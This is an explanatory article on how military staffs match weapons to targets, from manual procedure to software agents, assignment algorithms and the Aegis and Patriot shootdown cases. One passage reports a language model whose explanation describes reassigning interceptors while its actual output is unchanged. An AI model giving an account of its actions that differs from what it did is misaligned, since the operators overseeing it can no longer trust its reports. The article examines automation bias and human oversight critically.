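# From manual weapon-to-target matching to software agents in military command and control

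## How staffs match weapons to targets by hand, and what software agents change

Weapon-to-target matching is the part of military command and control in which a staff decides what to use against a given target. Command and control covers the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct their forces. The staff might choose a missile battery, aircraft or warship to strike the target, a jammer to blind its radar, or a cyber team to disrupt the network it depends on. These are all effectors, a term for anything that can produce a wanted effect on a target, including effects other than destruction.

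For decades staffs have done much of the work of matching weapons to targets by hand. Officers read several displays, message other units and compare the answers. In some headquarters, software now ranks the possible matches. Since 2026 the Pentagon has also been fielding software agents, which scan battlefield data continuously and present options before anyone asks. How much these agents change the work depends on what the staff did before, which public doctrine describes in some detail.

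### Planned and unplanned targets

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to include in the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, normally for a 24-hour period. Preparing one order takes 72 to 96 hours, so about five are usually in progress at once. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are identified too late for the order or that change after it has gone out. Staff do essentially the same work for these targets, but may have only minutes to do it.

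In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 percent of the aim points belonged to targets planned outside the tasking cycle, according to a military count cited in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. Yet most of the staff in an air operations center, the headquarters that plans and runs an air campaign, worked on deliberate planning. Lingel and colleagues judged that this left too few people and tools to handle dynamic targeting for a large number of sorties.

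### One launcher, six steps

In a hypothetical case, a truck carrying surface-to-air missiles leaves its hiding place to fire at passing aircraft. A modern system of this kind can switch on its tracking radar, fire, pack up and start to drive off within five to 30 minutes, according to figures that Lingel and colleagues cite. This example assumes the staff have 20 minutes.

Staffs follow six steps, colloquially called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by the Air Force's chief of staff, Gen. Ronald Fogleman, who predicted that forces would soon be able to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The US services' shared manual for the procedure, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques,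 and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, but the Air Force's own account of the steps is public.

In the find step, a drone's camera picks up a vehicle shaped like a launcher at the edge of a wood. At this point it is only a potential target. In the fix step, the staff point more sensors at the vehicle to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. They may have to pull a reconnaissance aircraft off another job. They also estimate how long the vehicle will stay exposed. In the track step, sensors follow it continuously. If they lose it under the trees, the staff go back to the fix step, and possibly to find.

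The staff match weapons to targets in the target step. They decide what effect they want. They check the launcher and its surroundings against the no-strike list of protected objects, such as hospitals, and against the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how forces may fight. They estimate the harm to civilians, compare the available effectors, draw up options and get approval. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

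In the engage step, the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator of the chosen weapon, who must receive and understand it. In the assess step, the staff use sensors to check the result and recommend a second attack if the first one failed.

An Italian reservation to NATO (2016) doctrine describes a longer sequence, with an "exploit" step before the assessment, and places positive identification of a dynamic target in the fix step. The steps also don't have to happen strictly in order. The U.S. Air Force advises commanders to run them in parallel where they can, and a drone that carries its own missile may find and fix a target almost at once.

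### What the staff check for each candidate

Suppose that fixing the launcher's position has used up six of the 20 minutes. The staff thinks of five candidate effectors: two fighters on patrol, an Army rocket battery, a destroyer with cruise missiles, a jamming aircraft and a cyber team. In manual assessment, people list these effectors, check each one against the target and choose, without software to rank them.

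The staff first check whether each weapon can reach the target. The fighters need enough fuel to get there and back, or a tanker on the way, and a route that avoids other air defences. The staff then check time to effect, which is how long each weapon would take to hit the target. If the target is exposed for 14 minutes and the fighters are nine minutes away, five minutes remain for all the other checks, the approval and the order. A cruise missile with a flight time of 25 minutes would arrive too late. The battery's rockets might arrive in three minutes, but someone first has to clear friendly aircraft from their path.

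Next the staff decide which munition to use and how many. Doctrine calls this weaponeering, which means estimating how much of a given means, explosive or otherwise, will produce the wanted effect. The estimate draws on the target's vulnerability, the accuracy of delivery and the reliability of the weapon. In the simplest textbook case, each munition succeeds independently with probability *p*, so the probability that at least one of *n* munitions succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 0.7, one munition gives a 70 percent chance of success, two give 91 percent and three about 97 percent. A commander who wants at least 90 percent needs two. The independence assumption easily fails in practice, since two bombs sent to the same wrong coordinates will both miss.

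The U.S. Air Force treats such results as statistical averages over many repetitions, which cannot predict the result of a single delivery. Targeteers, the specialists who do this work, have long used standard software for the calculation, so "by hand" does not mean without computers. Dynamic targeting shortens the calculation because the fighters carry whatever weapons the crew loaded for another mission, and the staff have less time to consider fuse settings or the direction of attack.

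Risk to civilians and friendly forces depends on the pairing as much as on the target. A munition acceptable against a launcher in an empty field may be unacceptable if the launcher is beside a farmhouse, and a special operations team nearby may rule out the rockets but not the jammer. The law also requires precautions in attack. The commander must weigh all this against the risk of doing nothing, which is that the launcher will shoot at the next aircraft.

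Each effector also has another task. If the fighters divert to the launcher, their original target may go unattacked. Air Force doctrine allows such a diversion only when the commander ranks the new target higher than the planned one, so the staff have to know what each candidate effector is doing and how important that task is.

Finally, someone with the authority to do so must approve the attack. The joint force commander, who directs all the services in an operation, can delegate the power to engage urgent targets to the air component commander, who can pass it on to the director of the air operations center or the chief of its combat operations division. That delegated authority is enough for aircraft under the air commander's control. For other aircraft, the commander who owns them has to agree to the diversion. The rocket battery is under a land commander, and the destroyer is under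 a naval commander. Some sensitive targets need a decision from above the joint force commander.

### Why the answers sit in different places

None of these questions is hard to state. The difficulty is that no single screen holds the answers.

The operational picture is the shared and regularly updated display of where friendly, hostile and civilian objects are and what state they are in. It may show two fighters accurately but leave out their remaining fuel, or that a colonel promised them to someone else ten minutes ago. Lingel and colleagues give two examples of information that software would struggle to collect: a plan of manoeuvre in a slide presentation, and a chat message with a new time for a cyber effect.

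In about 2019, the basic set-up of an air operations center included more than 40 applications spread over three to ten networks, according to a study based on site visits, interviews and technical documents. The two most widely installed were a chat program and ordinary office software, and neither had an interface with the other applications. Staff doing dynamic targeting therefore worked through separate databases and chains of command largely by talking and typing to each other. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges in its doctrine that some targeting systems cannot exchange data with the main target database and that staff improvise workarounds. Moving data between systems takes time, and staff can make an error each time they retype a coordinate.

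Better software alone would not remove the divisions, because many of them come from command structures and law. Aircraft get their missions from the air tasking order, most space assets from a space tasking order and cyber units from a cyberspace tasking order. Lingel and colleagues point out that US Space Command and US Cyber Command control many of these capabilities through their own chains of command, often at a higher level of secrecy than the air staff's. Some satellites can help only when they pass overhead. Gaining access to an enemy network can take far longer than the three-day planning cycle, and certain cyber effects need special approvals. The cyber team is therefore a realistic candidate against the launcher only if it prepared its access long before the truck left the wood.

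Liaison officers from the Army, naval forces and special operations forces sit with the air staff, say what their forces could contribute and check that no force fires into another's operation. They are also a bottleneck, since each team can handle only so many requests at a time. *Envisioning a New Command & Control (C2) Architecture for All-Domain Operations* (Niewood, Lee and Grant, 2021), a paper from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how commanders have only a limited view of everything they could use because each service or domain keeps its own assets and systems.

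The Pentagon's answer is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the aim of linking sensors and effectors across all services and with allies. Many programmes pursue it, and people have disagreed about its meaning from the start. Lingel and colleagues compared definitions of its predecessors and found three recurring ideas: using effects from one domain alongside or instead of those from another, sharing information across domains, and a common framework of command. For the launcher, CJADC2 would put the fighters, the rockets, the jammer and perhaps the cyber team on one list.

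### From manual assessment to an agent pipeline

Software can produce that list in two quite different ways.

A recommender ranks effectors for a target when a person asks it to. The battle manager, who directs units during combat, notices a launcher, judges it worth attention, selects it on the screen and requests options. The program gathers the data it can access on positions, munitions and tasks, estimates times and chances of success, and returns a ranking. The ranking is the weak point because it requires a common measure for unlike options. Lingel and colleagues describe research on a kind of market in which each unit's software offers the unit's services at a price that reflects the tasks the unit would have to drop. They identify calculating that price as the difficult part.

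A software agent is a program that works toward a set goal over many steps, calling data sources and tools without a new request for each step. Agents and other programs can form an agent pipeline that turns incoming data into ranked options. One agent might watch the operational picture for launchers, another might check the fuel and munitions of nearby units, and a third might assemble courses of action, which are proposed plans that name the effector, the supporting assets, the route and the timing. The battle manager may not learn of a launcher until three finished plans appear on the screen.

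This way, the operator can get much more done in the example's five minutes. But the software now determines which objects the operator considers and when, and a launcher it fails to flag may get no attention. The operator also sees a proposal for each case before forming a view of the situation.

Niewood and colleagues describe a fictional battle in which software helps identify targets and assign weapons to them. A satellite detects a flash that may be a missile launch. Software immediately requests a closer image, an aircraft supplies it within minutes, and a vision program on board recognises the launcher. An alert on the display interrupts a human analyst, who confirms the identification. An algorithm then allocates weapons to this and many other targets, and a fires officer reviews, changes and approves the plan before any order goes out. When jamming cuts units off from the allocation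 software, they continue with their earlier orders. The scenario illustrates how such a system is meant to work but offers no evidence that it does.

### Four functions that software can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of any human-machine system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function separately and to a different degree, so the word "automated" is too coarse to describe these differences. In the MITRE story, software does nearly all of the information gathering, splits the analysis with one analyst and proposes an action, while an officer makes the final decision.

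| Function | Manual assessment | Recommender | Agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff read displays and message units | Software collects data when someone asks | Agents collect data continuously |
| Analysing it | Staff estimate times, effects and risks | Software estimates them for the selected target | Agents estimate them for every object that meets set criteria |
| Choosing | Staff list the candidates and pick one | Software ranks, a person picks | Software ranks unasked, a person picks |
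| Acting | A person sends the order | A person sends it, or software does after approval | A person sends it, or software does after approval |

The bottom two rows, the choice and the order, hardly differ between a recommender and an agent pipeline. Someone who compares only those rows could miss that a recommender responds to a question, while an agent pipeline raises the question itself. An assessment should therefore consider who starts the process separately from how far each function is automated.

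Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An officer who no longer calls the rocket battery saves several minutes, but misses any hesitation in the battery commander's voice or any mention that the launch vehicle has been giving trouble since morning.

### Approval and supervision

The person at the end of the pipeline can either approve a proposed action before it happens or supervise, in which case the action goes ahead unless they stop it. Lingel and colleagues use the common phrase "on-the-loop" for the supervisory role.

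The ranked list on the screen may look identical whether the operator's role is approval or supervision. If the operator does nothing, because of doubt, distraction or a broken connection, a system that needs approval does not fire and the launcher escapes, while a supervised system fires the rockets. A single system can also mix the two roles, with supervision for sending a drone to take another picture and approval for the strike, so saying that a human is "in" or "on" the loop means little unless the reader knows which action it refers to.

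In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew a similar line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which is stricter than requiring a person's approval. A person may approve every strike and still exercise little judgment if the pace leaves no time to check or if automation bias sets in. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

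In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated that US forces had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. Each decision could have taken longer, since many people work in parallel and may have prepared some of the targets long before. The time spent on each approval can't be calculated from the declared total, which doesn't include the number of people approving targets or the hours they spent on it.

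## The assignment problem that the software solves

When the only target is one launcher, the staff only compare five options. With several targets, the choices depend on each other because a rocket fired at one launcher cannot be used on the next. Weapon-target assignment is the mathematical problem of distributing a limited set of effectors over a set of targets for the best overall effect. Fielded systems may use their own variants, but the standard version in the open literature is enough to show which factors a ranking includes and which it omits.

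### The formula

The mathematician Merrill Flood suggested a model of this kind at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to a letter in the journal *Operations Research*, *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*. A year later Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, simplified it so that the computing methods of the time could find a close approximation to the best plan. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the usual modern form:

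minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every effector i, where each xᵢⱼ is zero or a positive whole number.

Each i is a type of effector and each j is a target. Vⱼ is the value that someone has assigned to target j. One use of effector i succeeds against target j with probability pᵢⱼ, so the target survives it with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. The plan specifies xᵢⱼ, the number of times to use effector i against target j, and Wᵢ is the number of uses of effector i available. Π multiplies the survival probabilities for all the shots at one target, and Σ adds the results over all targets. The expression is therefore the total target value that the staff should expect to survive the attack.

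The total value of the targets is fixed, so minimising the value that survives is the same as maximising the value the attack destroys. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) uses the second form, which is easier to follow in an example because a higher score is better.

As in the weaponeering estimate, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the shots are independent. The formula also has no term for harm to civilians, timing or who must approve. Designers have to add these, for example by forcing xᵢⱼ to zero for a forbidden pairing. Ahuja and colleagues mention other additions, such as a minimum or maximum number of weapons per target.

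### Two targets and two effectors

Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 9, and two effectors have one shot each. Effector 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B. Effector 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 against A and 0.2 against B.

An officer who takes the best single match first will send effector 1 to A, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Effector 2 then goes to B and adds 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, for a total of 10.8. Swapping the targets raises the total to 15.2, because effector 1 gains 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 against B and effector 2 gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 against A. Effector 1 is better against both targets, but the swap works because effector 2 is nearly as effective against A and much less effective against B.

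Now let bad weather cut effector 2's chances to 0.1 against A and 0.05 against B, while nobody updates the table of probabilities. The software still recommends the second plan and still shows a score of 15.2. The plan is really worth 7.2 + 1.0 = 8.2. The right plan is now the officer's original one, at 9 + 0.45 = 9.45, but it sits second on the list with a score of 10.8. The solver has calculated correctly from old data. An operator who sees a lead of 4.4 points has no reason to doubt it unless the display also shows the age of the weather report. (Software in a 2025 Air Force trial made a weather error too.)

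The target values also come from people. If an intelligence officer suspects that B is a decoy and lowers its value from 9 to 2, the best plan in good weather becomes sending both effectors to A, even though the weapons have not changed. That plan scores 9.8, compared with 9.6 for sending one to each target.

The basic formula also gives no reason to hold weapons back, because any shot with some chance of success lowers the expected surviving value, even a third missile at a target that is almost certainly destroyed already. In *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody fires everything they have, and suggest adding a cost for each weapon used. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* includes such a cost for each type of weapon.

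If effector 1 is scarce and the staff subtract 8 from the value of any plan that uses it, the best plan in good weather is to hold it back and send effector 2 to A. The table gives the expected value destroyed, less any deduction, for four of the nine possible plans.

| Plan | Good weather | Bad weather | Good weather, charge of 8 | Bad weather, charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to A, 2 to B | 10.8 | 9.45 | 2.8 | 1.45 |
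| 1 to B, 2 to A | 15.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Both to A | 9.8 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Hold 1, 2 to A | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

In good weather, effector 1 adds 7.2 to the best result, so the software keeps it in reserve if the penalty for using it is above 7.2. It therefore recommends using effector 1 if the staff sets the penalty at 7, but not if they set it at 8. In bad weather, effector 1 adds more because effector 2 can do so little, and the software recommends using it even with a penalty of 8.

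No charge for using a resource is obviously correct. *Considerations for Cross Domain/Mission Resource Allocation and Replanning* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Navy, explains that a commander needs a resource now, while other missions may need it at the same time or later. The charge is a guess about those missions, and the staff must express it in the same units as the value of a target. A list that shows only the final scores hides that guess, along with the target values and the age of the data. The operator may then assume that a difference of a few points reflects the weapons themselves, when it actually results from a number a colleague entered the day before.

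### Why larger problems are hard

Two effectors and two targets allow nine plans, since each effector can go to either target or stay in reserve. If ten effectors can each go to one of 20 targets or stay in reserve, there are 21¹⁰ plans, or about 17 trillion. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about 193 days to check them all, and about 11 years if there were an eleventh effector.

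A problem can have a huge number of possible plans and still be easy to solve. If each target can receive at most one shot, every pairing has a fixed score, and a plan's score is the sum of the scores of its pairings. This is the same as assigning people to jobs, one person per job. Kuhn published an efficient method for that problem in 1955, now called the Hungarian method because it builds on the work of two Hungarian mathematicians. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of effectors or targets, so a problem twice as large takes about eight times as long. The best plan in good weather, with no charge, is one-to-one, but the officer still missed it by taking the best match first.

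In the general problem, several effectors can attack the same target, so the value of each attack depends on the others. Effector 2 adds 8 if it attacks target A alone, but only 0.8 if effector 1 also attacks A, because effector 1 would probably destroy A anyway. A single fixed score for pairing effector 2 with A therefore cannot be right in both cases.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed plan reaches a given score, but nobody has found a method that quickly finds the best plan in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists consider hard. The problem is easier when all the weapons are identical, even if targets can receive several shots. A planner can then build the best possible plan by repeatedly adding the shot that gains the most.

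*Algorithm Suite for Defensive Weapons Allocation* (1987), an unpublished Bell Labs paper on the decisions of a battle manager facing ballistic missiles, gives the problem's NP-completeness as its reason for using approximate methods. But the proof of NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a good algorithm may still be fast on the problems that staffs actually meet.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver finds the best plan for the numbers it receives and proves that no other plan is better, without checking every one. In branch and bound, the solver divides the plans into groups and calculates an optimistic limit on how good any plan in each group could be, often by allowing a weapon to be split into fractions. If that limit is worse than a plan it has already found, the solver discards the whole group.

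The product in the formula makes good limits hard to calculate. One remedy goes back to Manne, who credited it to the mathematician George Dantzig. Taking logarithms turns the product of survival probabilities into a sum. The formula still contains a curve, which the solver can approximate with a few straight segments.

Newer solvers also choose from a different set of options. Pytlak and colleagues explain that the solver picks one complete combination of effectors for each target, so each combination's score already includes the interaction between shots. Ten effectors give 1,023 possible combinations per target, and hundreds give far too many to list, so the solver starts with a few. It finds the best plan using those and works out a temporary price for each effector, which reflects how much less the plan would achieve against the other targets without it. It then looks for new combinations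 that are worth more than the total price of their effectors, adds them and repeats until it finds no more. These prices resemble the ones in the market that Lingel and colleagues described, except that they reflect only the targets in the table, so a mission that nobody has entered doesn't affect them.

Solution methods have improved quickly. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods solved problems with up to 80 of each exactly, and found nearly optimal plans for 200 of each within seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that handles 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop, and finds exact solutions in seconds that previously took hours.

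Pytlak and colleagues used the same approach on an ordinary desktop computer and took 184 seconds to assign 10,000 weapons to 10,000 targets. Solving time depended as much on the balance between weapons and targets as on the size of the problem. With 5,000 of each, the solver took 22 seconds, but it took almost 20 minutes when the number of weapons rose to 7,500. These were artificial test problems with complete tables of probabilities. Still, the 2,000 targets of the 2026 Iran campaign would be a small problem for such a solver. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a staff that already has the probabilities and values.

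Speed also lets a staff solve the problem again after each round of fire. Pytlak and colleagues simulated 400 weapons against 400 targets, first in one volley and then in three rounds with a damage check after each. Firing in three rounds cut the average surviving value roughly in half, from 2,458 to about 1,300, and each new calculation took less than three seconds on average. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, it did not clearly help, because there were too few weapons for the damage checks to be useful. The simulation assumed that no new targets appeared and that every damage check was correct. In practice, a staff might wrongly report a launcher as destroyed and leave it out of the next calculation.

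### Heuristic and learned solvers

A heuristic is a quick method that usually finds a good plan but cannot guarantee the best. The marginal-return heuristic repeatedly adds the shot that gains the most, given the shots already chosen. In the two-target example, its plan scores 10.8, the same as the officer's. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which starts from a reasonable plan and looks for ways to improve it by exchanging weapons between targets. In the example, one exchange raises the score from 10.8 to 15.2.

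Heuristics remain useful where no central computer has all the data. In an auction method, each interceptor bids for targets and exchanges bids with its neighbours, so the group can still agree on a plan when some connections fail. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts the marginal-return idea to groups of agents that must limit their communication.

A learned solver gets its method from training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to obtain a higher reward. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained such a program to direct four effectors against 50 attacking drones. Over 500 simulated attacks, the average damage was 40.7 percent of the possible maximum, compared with 52.1 percent for a hand-written rule. The simulated sensors used in training made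 errors, correctly classifying a drone with a large explosive charge only 70 percent of the time. An exact solver, by contrast, treats the values in its table as true. Palmas compared the program only with the rule and with random choice, so the result does not show how close it came to the best possible defence.

The values that people assign are harder to find in a learned solver. Palmas gave the three defended zones values of 2, 5 and 10 and used them to calculate the reward during training. The trained program receives the positions of the drones and estimates of their explosive power, but not the values of the zones. If a commander decides that the second zone now matters most, the developers would have to train the program again because it has no zone values to adjust.

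*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its learned model outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact solver that runs to completion finds the best possible plan, so a learned model can outperform it on the same formulation only by being faster, or by finding a better plan when the solver is stopped early.

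### What a language model adds and spoils

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center had a language model assign interceptors to targets directly. They simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten targets that flew straight. At each step, their program sent the model the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment, and the model returned a list of target numbers within one or two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and conventional solvers did about as well.

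The test provides little evidence of the model's own ability, because the first assignment came from the Hungarian method or a random draw, and the model was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. The test also used GPT-4o mini, a small model that current models far surpass. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider it an advantage that nobody had to set numerical weights for distance, speed and priority. But the model still has to trade these off, and without set weights the operator cannot look up how it does so.

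The model's explanations may not match its assignments. In the sample reply that Autenrieb and Ostermann print, the explanation describes reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one. Their program checks the format of each reply, queries the model again if the reply is malformed, and switches to a conventional solver after repeated failures. These checks can confirm that a target number exists, but they can't establish whether the model chose the right target.

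A language model could instead set up the problem and leave the calculation to an exact solver. It would read orders, chat messages and reports and turn them into values, probabilities, charges and limits. In the example, if the model read the weather report and corrected effector 2's probabilities, the solver would choose the plan worth 9.45 instead of the one worth 8.2.

The same translation can also spoil the result of a correct calculation. Suppose a commander writes that the staff should save effector 1 unless they really need it. The model could turn this into a ban on using it, a penalty of 8 for using it, or a penalty of 7. All three are defensible readings of the order, but in good weather the first two would lead the solver to keep the effector in reserve and the third would lead it to fire. The model could also mistakenly enter the probabilities of survival instead of the probabilities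 of success. The solver would then choose the plan worth 10.8 over the one worth 15.2 and report it as optimal. A format check would not catch the mistake, because every number would still lie between 0 and 1.

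## Aegis and Patriot: early automation in naval and ground-based air defence

A solver uses the numbers in its table without checking whether they are true. In air defence, software has supplied many of those numbers since the 1980s, because a crew facing a missile has no time to look them up. Crews of two American systems, Aegis and Patriot, have shot down aircraft they would never knowingly have attacked.

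Aegis is a combat system on US Navy warships that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missile launchers. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Eighteen countries operate the system, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington research centre CSIS.

### From choosing to supervising

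Before an air defence system can assign interceptors, it has to rank the threats. A simple way is to rank them by the time left to fire. Suppose one missile will land in 120 seconds and an interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach it, so the crew must fire within 70 seconds. A second missile will land in 100 seconds, but an interceptor can reach it in 20, which leaves 80 seconds. The first missile is more urgent, although it will land later. The assignment software can then exclude pairings that would miss their deadlines. This method depends on the software classifying each object correctly, because it would also calculate a deadline for shooting down a friendly jet misclassified as a missile.

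Crews of older systems such as Hawk made more of the choices themselves than Patriot crews do. Patriot crews approve each launch in semi-automatic mode and supervise in automatic mode. In either mode, they can abort an interceptor in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets, where objects are far easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode is also mostly all-or-nothing, and once operators have switched it on, they can influence its logic at only a few points.

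When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles were too fast for people to handle step by step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. According to Hawley, the Army became too confident in the automatic mode after the war, then cut training and assigned less experienced people to crews.

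Less is public about the Aegis modes. Crews enter some of their rules for fighting into the ship's computers in advance, but the Navy removed the section on those rules from the public version of its best-known Aegis inquiry. The remaining text indicates that one ship can use several modes at once. Aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, the captain had to turn a key to fire the long-range missiles, while one of the short-range guns was in automatic mode with a hold on firing.

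### Iran Air 655: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Rear Adm. William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and the buttons operators pressed.

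The Airbus took off at 06:47 Universal Time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian small boats. The ship's radar detected the airliner at once, 47 nautical miles away.

An operator then tried to read the identifying code from the aircraft's transponder. He selected the aircraft's track on his screen, but the equipment kept receiving signals from the area where the aircraft had been when he selected it. He left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and he announced an F-14 fighter. The airliner was sending a civilian code throughout. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the identification.

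Recent experience made a fighter seem likely. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But the ships had chosen which aircraft to challenge, so these counts did not reflect overall traffic, which included more than 1,000 commercial flights across the region every week.

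The Vincennes sent repeated warnings on the civilian and military emergency frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian frequency because they were busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The captain, Will Rogers, had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crew member who passed air information to the commanders began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. It had reached 13,500 feet when two missiles hit it. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously rejects information that doesn't fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation. The range was falling, and the crew member may have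 confused it with altitude, or reported ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

Rogers relied on an air-warfare adviser whose console showed the correct altitude. The adviser passed on the report without looking at the console, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The four large screens that the commanders shared could not show altitude in real time.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information would have been decisive. Gen. George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had already held fire once, so he may not have made up his mind when the false reports began. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis had worked as designed, and that nobody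 had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which the crew still had to do.

### Patriot in 2003: wrong data, obedient crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, so two of their 11 engagements were against their own side. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

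The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew fired.

Commanders then added a check before any launch by having the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Since the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

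The safeguard had turned a routine order into permission to fire, and the officer who gave the order either did not know this or forgot. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, which Hawley considered unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and its crews' training to trust the software, were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile.

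At that ratio, even a very reliable classifier will make mistakes. If each of 60 Patriot units had observed each sortie once, they would have made 2.46 million observations. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a million, the software would have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat two or three times. The crews had to catch those few errors among millions of correct classifications. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who ordered a study of the crews after the shootdowns, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

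Hawley, who led that study, found that the Army had trusted the automation naively and had prepared its crews badly for supervising it, training them largely through rote drills. He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him that he had predicted everything.

Telling crews to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner in 1988. In 2003 it was part of the problem.

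### What the services changed

Fogarty recommended that the large Aegis screens be able to show altitude and that the transponder equipment follow the selected track automatically. Crowe added that the screens should mark aircraft as ascending or descending. Fogarty also proposed that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, that radio warnings state the position and course of the aircraft being warned, and that the air-warfare adviser stop doubling as a radio operator. The first two changes directly address the errors aboard the Vincennes, because they would let a commander notice a false report at a glance. The inquiry ended before anyone could test them.

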